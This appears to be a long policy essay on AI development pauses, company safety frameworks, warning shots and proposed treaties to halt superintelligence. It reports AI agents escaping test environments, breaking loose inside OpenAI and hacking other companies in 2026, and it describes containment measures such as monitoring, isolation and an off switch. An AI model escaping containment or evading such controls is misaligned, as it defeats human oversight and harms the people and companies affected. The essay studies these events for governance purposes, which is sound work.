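After these incidents, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" for now, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

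A threshold rule lets a developer continue until a test suggests danger, whereas a safety-case rule requires the developer to show that continuing is safe. The safety-case rule is well suited to cases where tests repeatedly fail to rule out danger, since that result would count against continuing even if nobody had proved that the model had crossed a threshold. However, the dispute would then be over whether the safety case is good enough rather than whether the model has reached the threshold, and a company that judges its own case may be too easily persuaded.

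OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone.

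The document also introduces the Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into a particular program. If the Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. This is good engineering and a clear improvement on two and a half hours, but it shortens only the time between the order and the stop. People may still take hours to decide whether to give the order.

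### Did the framework bind OpenAI?

One reading of these events is that an if-then commitment worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and calls the August pause the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development for safety. OpenAI accepted what it described as great cost and delays to its frontier research. It told the public about an unreleased model when no law clearly required it to. It also didn't use the escape clause, although it expected other companies to match Astra's abilities soon.

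In June 2025, as its models approached the framework's High level for biology, OpenAI described the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, treats this as an earlier case of the framework having some effect. Constantin also asks whether OpenAI had acted in time, since its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered.

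The other reading is that OpenAI judged itself, started rewriting its rules halfway through, and carried on. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by August 18, eleven days after the notice about Astra. OpenAI employees then wrote the stricter requirements and judged that Astra met them, while the company was preparing to sell it.

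On September 1, OpenAI applied essentially the same definition of Critical as in April 2025. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of reaching that threshold could have decided that Astra fell just short. The standard for adequate safeguards was new, and the framework had left OpenAI the most freedom in setting it.

There was also a dispute about who was doing the judging. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Jain, in a response that Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) added to an article on the closure. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now had responsibility for separate areas such as biology and hacking. This arrangement could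 work well, but the reorganisation was badly timed and makes it harder to tell who is looking at the risks as a whole.

It is hard to know how much of the delay the framework caused. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. But according to Fortune, the company had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI might have paused some training without any framework, as it did in September. The August 7 restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework mattered, because they followed directly from the test results and OpenAI cited its own rule to justify them.

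Both readings therefore seem partly right. The framework probably made OpenAI act sooner and more openly, but the events don't show that OpenAI would have kept a valuable model off the market for six months.

### Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic had its own "cannot rule out" result in May 2025, about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. It had prepared stricter safeguards for this case, called AI Safety Level 3, and activated them the day it released the model. They included classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

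This is a cleaner example of an if-then commitment than Astra. The safeguards it required already existed, so Anthropic could act on an uncertain result without delaying the model for long. But it was also an easier case, because Anthropic didn't have to give up much. About a week earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by some insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for making this change quietly.

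In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models, regardless of what its competitors did, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

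Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company probably could not achieve some of the security needed at higher levels, such as protection against the most capable states, without government help.

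The last two reasons come from what Anthropic learned by trying to follow its policy. The first reason is a weaker one for changing course, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause even if others don't is useful only in a race, and Anthropic withdrew it as the race intensified. If every leading developer reasons the same way, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

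On the other hand, if Anthropic had really come to believe that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, it was better to say so than to keep the promise on paper and find a way around it later. Outsiders could at least stop relying on the promise.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. This is a serious objection because, although regular risk reports may well contain more information than a threshold, a 100-page report doesn't provide a clear signal to stop.

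The difference between the two companies became visible in August 2026. OpenAI had paused some training, while Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the evidence as a 186-page risk report. Anthropic's argument resembles a safety case, and it could be right, since good safeguards are supposed to make pauses unnecessary. But Anthropic can always revise the argument, so it is a weak commitment.

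OpenAI's experience also bears on the claim that pausing alone is self-defeating. The company stopped some of its most important work twice in about three months and was still one of the leading developers in November. This suggests that a company can pause for a few weeks without falling far behind. It is weak evidence about a year-long pause, the kind Anthropic had most reason to fear.

### What makes a commitment hold

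A company with purely financial motives will keep a promise to pause if the expected penalty for breaking it is larger than the loss from keeping it. Let *v* be the chance that outsiders notice a breach, *F* the penalty if they do, *w* the weekly loss from pausing, and *n* the number of weeks that the pause lasts. The company keeps its promise if

*vF* > *wn*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $100 million a week, mostly because customers leave for competitors, and lasts ten weeks. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. If the competitors have to pause too, the weekly loss might fall to $20 million, because the customers have nowhere better to go. If the safeguards are also almost ready, the pause might last four weeks, and a penalty of just over $160 million would be enough.

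Real companies also have staff who care about keeping promises, and a bad reputation can hurt them more than any fine. Still, the model shows why the main conditions for a reliable commitment reinforce each other. Outside verification raises *v*, legal force raises *F*, binding competitors lowers *w*, and preparing the measures beforehand lowers *n*.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July break-in and publish their own reports. Letting outsiders decide whether a model may go on sale would be a much bigger step, and the framework doesn't give them that power. Outside testers can supply evidence, but OpenAI decides when to ask for it and how to act on it. OpenAI has since supported Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which could eventually make outside checks depend less on the company's invitation.

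By September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a coordinated voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that they might find it hard to agree. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds would apply to every developer, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. The proposal so far has only a rough trigger and a rough measure. A workable agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

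**Legal force.** California's law on frontier AI legally binds the largest developers to the safety frameworks they publish, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. In the first example above, that is less than the developer would lose by pausing for two hours, even if the state catches every breach. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. If that fine applied to broken promises to pause, it would be too small to deter a breach in the first example but large enough in the second.

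A legal duty can also fail to cover the most important promise, which in OpenAI's case is to halt development. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote for Californian and EU law, apply to models it has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. The promise to halt development is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, and concerns models that have not yet been released.

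The Californian law also lets companies change their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Companies would find it harder to rewrite the rules under pressure if changes that weaken a commitment took effect only six months after they were announced. Stricter rules could still apply immediately. The delay would slow down a company that had good reasons for a change, but a model that had just reached a threshold would remain subject to the rule its developer wrote before the model reached it.

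Having measures ready beforehand is the condition that a developer can most easily meet alone. Anthropic had its stricter safeguards ready in May 2025 and could activate them without waiting for proof. OpenAI had not finished its standard for the Critical level by August 2026, and had to write one while expensive work stood idle. Every week of unfinished preparation makes the promise more expensive to keep, which makes the company more likely to find a reason to break it.

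Being ready to carry out a measure includes having tested it. By September 20, OpenAI had monitors, people on call and a 30-minute rule, but it took hours to stop one job. Testing the off switch on a single unimportant job might have shown that it didn't work. A company that has promised to stop has to be able to, so it is best to find such faults before the commitment applies.

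## How alarming events change politics

No company can make its competitors pause, so a rule that binds all of them has to come from governments. Governments often write such rules only after something has frightened people, but most frightening events lead to no new rules. For decades, political scientists have studied why only some of these events lead to new rules, mostly in the United States.

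### From shock to law

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three things go on largely independently: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes, for instance after an election. A major new policy becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so people with a favourite proposal keep it ready, sometimes for years, and present it as a solution to whatever problem comes along.

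A disaster can open a policy window, although Kingdon thought it rarely did so by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already had, or come soon after similar events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines such "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Accidents inside AI companies often don't meet the last condition, because the company may know about them for weeks before anyone else does.

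On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing since the mid-1970s about who should pay for oil spills, without passing a comprehensive law. President George H. W. Bush signed one, the Oil Pollution Act, on August 18, 1990, less than 17 months after the spill.

People have to settle on a cause before they can choose a remedy. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress tightened the rules for crews. It could have stopped there and treated the spill as one man's failure, since the captain had been drinking ashore before the ship sailed, but it also blamed the design of the ships and required new tankers to have double hulls.

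Birkland found that organised experts make a big difference at this stage. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed for safer buildings. No comparable group campaigned after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief for victims.

If nobody has a proposal ready, interest usually fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, realises how much it would cost, and moves on.

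### What a warning shot needs

The essay on warning shots that favours a halt to frontier AI development turns similar ideas into eight conditions. To prompt effective action against superintelligence, an event has to meet all of them:

- It is likely enough to happen.
- It happens while there is still time to act.
- It makes a strong impression on people.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to the danger step by step.
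- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
- It makes people hostile to further AI development instead of keen to have more.
- Well-placed advocates have a suitable policy ready.

A cyberattack's sophistication is a poor guide to the impression it will make. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

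Some of the conditions conflict. A policy can only be ready if somebody expected the event, but the more people expected it, the less surprising it will be. The best case is probably an event that specialists have predicted in detail and most of the public has never thought about.

Whether a warning shot has to meet the hostility condition also depends on the goal. The Exxon Valdez spill would have failed the condition, since it never turned Americans against shipping oil, but it still led to a useful law on tankers. Someone who wants safer AI companies needs much less from a warning shot than someone who wants no superintelligence. The essay's conclusion that quite plausibly no warning shot will bring about an appropriate response applies to the second goal.

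### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect little

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the signs will ever be clear. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect each attempted escape to be only a little more competent than the last, so people will be used to such attempts by the time one succeeds.

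A disaster that people survive would have to come from a fairly weak AI, and developers could draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the trick worked only because the model wasn't capable enough to detect it, and that a more capable model would fix the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and other experts had warned for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side, but they think even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest work. In August 2025 that work continued largely unhindered around the world, though the American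 government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

They concede that a small AI disaster could set off a strong reaction. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to do it and now had an excuse. Politicians might likewise use an accident with a weak AI to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were prepared. This fits Kingdon's theory, in which a policy window favours people who have a proposal ready, even if the proposal has little to do with what happened.

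The last comparison is with the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts on January 27, 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

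That still seems right about the models themselves. But after the escapes of 2026, OpenAI could work out how its agents had reached the internet, and it rebuilt its barriers and off switch. A developer can learn a lot about containing a model from a warning shot without learning why the model misbehaved.

### One moment or a long build-up?

Grace looked at how people came to worry about several other dangers and found hardly anything like a fire alarm, but admitted knowing little about some of the cases. The ozone case is worth examining in detail because campaigners cite it as a model for AI.

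In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for it. Grace considers this report the closest thing to an alarm in the ozone case, because several countries restricted CFCs after it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Interest then faded, partly because scientists lowered their estimates of the eventual damage in the early 1980s.

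On March 22, 1985, countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut their use of CFCs. On May 16, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Few people had expected a loss on that scale. Formal negotiations on cuts began in December 1986, and on September 16, 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out.

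*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), a TIME column by the head of the campaign group ControlAI, presents the ozone hole as a threat that the world stopped by quickly coming together. The treaty came only 28 months after the hole was discovered, but by then the theory of ozone depletion was 13 years old and diplomats had a convention to build on. Producers could also switch to other chemicals at a tolerable price, whereas an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

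Scientists and officials adopted precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, without a disaster to prompt them. A few scientists became uneasy in the early 1970s about experiments with tumour viruses. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. American officials issued guidelines in June 1976. Grace notes that some scientists opposed these measures until the end. It helped that the field was small and that the government paid for much of the research, so officials could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants.

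Hiroshima is Grace's best candidate for a single fire-alarm moment, because on August 6, 1945, the whole world had reason to take nuclear weapons seriously. But it wasn't clear what response would have been the equivalent of evacuating a building. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to more political action, though it killed very few people. Within ten months, the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, after negotiating on and off since 1958.

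Concern about COVID came in waves, and Grace doubts that there was ever near-universal agreement on anything. Worry about climate change also grew without one decisive event that Grace knows of, and one political side came to expect it of its members. Grace thinks this may be a common later stage in how concern spreads. People stop being embarrassed about their fear once they have allies who share it, but people on the other side then become embarrassed to share it. If this happened with AI, it would end the awkwardness that Yudkowsky wrote about but make it harder to assemble a majority for a law.

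The few cases Grace happened to know something about fit Kingdon's account fairly well, though they can't prove much. The ozone hole and the missile crisis sped up work that was already under way, while Hiroshima came before anyone had a plan that both sides could accept.

### Alarms that people raise on purpose

People who don't want to wait for an event sometimes try to sound the alarm themselves. An early attempt, the online post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), responded to a week of impressive AI papers in April 2022. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to switch to campaigning about AI. Its author thought there was a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away, which means between 2025 and 2029. Readers objected that the post contained no plan,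 and within days the author withdrew the call as "rash and ill-conceived", though the estimate has held up better.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company stopped. Yudkowsky explained in TIME that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little.

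Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because signing didn't commit them to any specific action.

President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety two days later. The letters probably helped prompt these actions, but ChatGPT had come out less than a year before, and its effect is hard to separate from theirs. A president can issue an executive order quickly while political attention is high, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly, as President Donald Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

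In October 2025 a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 60,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. Ball thought the ban would require an official place to build it, which would concentrate the technology in governments that already have armies and police. His question is a good one about the statement's exception. A ban with no exception would avoid the problem, but fewer people would sign.

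The Center for AI Safety organised another statement in November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. This range makes the criticism harder to dismiss as the view of one faction. But people who agree that Anthropic is unsafe can want opposite responses, so the statement is of limited use to a legislator.

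### The test of 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, became much more active online in June, and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the incidents had been worse than it had suggested. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic had also broken into companies from supposedly secure environments. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it.

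The rough judgments below compare these incidents with two earlier shocks. They leave out the condition that an event be likely, since all three happened.

| Condition | Ozone hole | COVID, as a warning about laboratories | AI escapes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | Yes | Yes, for the next pandemic | Probably |
| Strong impression | Yes, thanks to satellite images | Overwhelming | Moderate, as few people lost anything |
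| Sudden | Fairly | Yes | No, the news came out over months |
| Surprising | Yes, even to specialists | To most people | To most people |
| Clear cause | Not at first | Disputed to this day | Yes, the companies admitted it |
| Hostility to the cause | Enough to restrict CFCs | Split along political lines | Growing |
| Response ready | Largely | Yes, but with little support | In Europe more than in America |

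The escapes did best on attribution, the criterion that the essay on warning shots expected a pandemic to fail. Even so, people could blame the escapes on several different causes. Better barriers are the remedy if the cause was careless security, but they won't be enough if it was the pace of the race between companies.

Public attention peaked when Jacob Coxon announced on X, on September 8 or 9 depending on the time zone, that he had left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views within a week, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan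 yet. Others suspected a marketing ploy, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job".

Coxon's post revealed no new ability or accident, so it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It is closer to what Grace describes, where a person who takes responsibility for calling something dangerous can work better as an alarm than a technical result. A summer of escapes had also given people a reason to believe him. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

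Later that month AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, lists the events. On September 21 a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. AI safety had never received nearly this much attention at the UN, but only about a ninth of the UN's members adopted the declaration, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

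Trump's position changed mostly in tone. In mid-September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of a slower pace, he called the warnings a "hoax". He used the word again on September 19 while announcing an "AI Force" to look out for the bad side of AI. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) notes that nobody knew what it would do, and that Trump thought existing courts and laws were enough. By October 4 it had become a "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that it was meant to keep America in the lead. In November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

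The European Commission could respond faster because it already had the AI Act, which legislators had agreed on in 2024, long before any of these agents existed. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on December 4 Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Congress had no such law. By early December its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had passed.

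Polls suggest that the public was worried well before the escapes. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still about half in 2025. The biggest recent jump came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, without any disaster. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. These polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what politicians need to know.

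It is too early to call 2026 a failed warning shot. Less than five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, attention is high and proposals exist. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress took almost 17 months to enact the Oil Pollution Act. But oil tankers changed little in that time, whereas AI time horizons, as measured by METR, will grow about 26-fold over 17 months if they keep doubling every 3.6 months.

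### Whether to wait for another warning shot

Miotti (2026) wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", according to the summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) similarly urges people to heed the signs they already have. The history above makes it easy to argue for acting now, because laws and treaties take years and the next event may be no clearer than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence would give no warning that people could survive.

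One reply is that frightened governments write bad rules. A commenter on the 2022 post expected a successful fire alarm to bring "poorly targeted bans" and to shift power from researchers to bureaucrats, as politicians tried to show they were doing everything they could. One precedent is the Patriot Act, a long law on surveillance and much else. Congress passed it within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and many members had little time to read it.

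But this is at least as much an argument against waiting. A government that starts drafting only after the next disaster will have the least time and the most frightened voters. Starting now would let it hold hearings and copy a useful feature of the Montreal Protocol, whose signatories agreed to modest initial cuts and regular reviews of the science. They could tighten the treaty within three years because they had planned to revisit it.

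The worry that alarm will speed up the race is harder to answer. Einstein's 1939 warning to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program. Yudkowsky's career is another example. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer, and that Sam Altman once credited him with doing more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still competing with each other and with foreign rivals in September 2026, though both had paused some evaluations to improve their monitoring. Trump's task force shows how easily a government can turn a warning about superintelligence into a reason to build it first.

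*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) starts from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same argument and calls for Britain to start with a ban at home. The argument works if governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thinks its own companies could control one will want to build it before a rival does. Warnings that dwell on how powerful AI will be may therefore do harm, while evidence that developers can't control the models they already have should make superintelligence less attractive to build. The escapes of 2026 are evidence of this lack of control, so they help Miotti's case more than another benchmark record would.

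## Stabilisation: slowing or halting AI development

Stabilisation includes both Miotti's treaty, which would ban superintelligence outright, and a two-week pause in one company's training. People who support one may think the other useless or dangerous.

### What people mean by slowing down

A short pause gives developers time to install safeguards they already know how to build, but it does little about a danger that nobody knows how to fix. During OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, staff had test environments to isolate and an off switch to repair.

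Many people in the industry prefer to talk about "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI improves. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter on pacing, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) quotes them, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. The Decoder notes that they asked for the ability to slow development if necessary, not for a pause.

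Mowshowitz collected reactions to the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progress much faster than it was at the time.

A long halt is a much bigger undertaking. Governments would stop frontier development everywhere until researchers could show it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

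A lasting settlement would leave no company or country able to build dangerous AI alone, even after a halt ended. The AI Futures Project's plan is a step towards this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

These aims need different levels of agreement. A single alarmed company can pause by itself, but a halt needs at least the United States and China to agree, and a settlement has to last after people are no longer alarmed.

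### Using the first advanced AI to end the danger

One older idea for a lasting settlement is that a single group could impose it without anyone else's agreement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how the first project to build a superintelligence might gain enough of an advantage to control the world. Yudkowsky later argued that a careful group would have to use its lead for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers train AI on, though he said nobody should actually do this.

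The argument for a pivotal act is that the world is in acute danger as long as several groups can build a superintelligence and any of them might do it carelessly. Persuading all of them to stop may be impossible, but a pivotal act needs only one group that is ahead of the others and can control its AI.

The obvious objection is that a group able to destroy every AI chip could do almost anything else, and nobody could vote it out. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act does harm, because it gives competitors who hear of the plan more reason to race and outsiders less reason to trust the group. He thought many institutions should share the work of making the world safe.

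*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a national version of the idea, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. Under this plan, a fire-alarm milestone would be a reason to speed up. A single project could apply safeguards more easily and might keep the technology from spreading. But it would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep control of its AI, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home.

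In *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Kanchwala writes that Sam Altman has warned about both losing control of AI and leaving it in the hands of a few. Guarding against both is hard because governments can supervise three developers more easily than thirty, but each of the three would have more power.

### The halt proposed by MIRI

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Its researchers want governments to first build an "off switch", the equipment, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They think this should be uncontroversial, since people can want the ability to stop without wanting to stop now. It will probably be more controversial than they suggest, because opponents of a halt will see that an off switch makes one more likely.

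Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty to halt AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives to join, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

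**Limits on training.** The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would not. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵, is ten times the proposed cap. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, used about four and five times as much computing power as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model.

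Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

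The chip limit supports the training limits by making banned runs slow. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, the size of the smallest banned run. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, could do it in a week, so inspectors can't wait for a suspicious training run before looking for the chips.

Counting chips is already difficult. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in Congress about Nvidia chips that reportedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of this. One senator pressed him on his claim earlier in the year that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

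The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. At first they would need continuous physical access to the AI chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking, which would mean fewer inspections and fewer restrictions on harmless uses.

**Limits on research.** The training limits would constrain AI capabilities less as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Anthropic illustratively assumes, a run at the 10²⁴ limit in late 2026 would produce a model somewhat more capable than DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and used about four times as much computing power. Three years later, a run at the same limit would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing power in late 2026. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances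 AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Research is harder for inspectors to find than a warehouse full of chips, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere. Existing AI agents could also do some of the banned research on chips that officially only run existing models. The ban would probably still slow progress a lot, mainly because most people wouldn't want to break the law for a result they couldn't publish or test at scale, but it seems very unlikely to stop progress completely.

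**Joining in stages.** Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the full treaty soon, so they propose building up to it gradually. A sensible order would be to start with reporting and inspections, which governments could drop fairly easily, then cap training runs at the size of today's largest, and lower the cap only once inspections were working.

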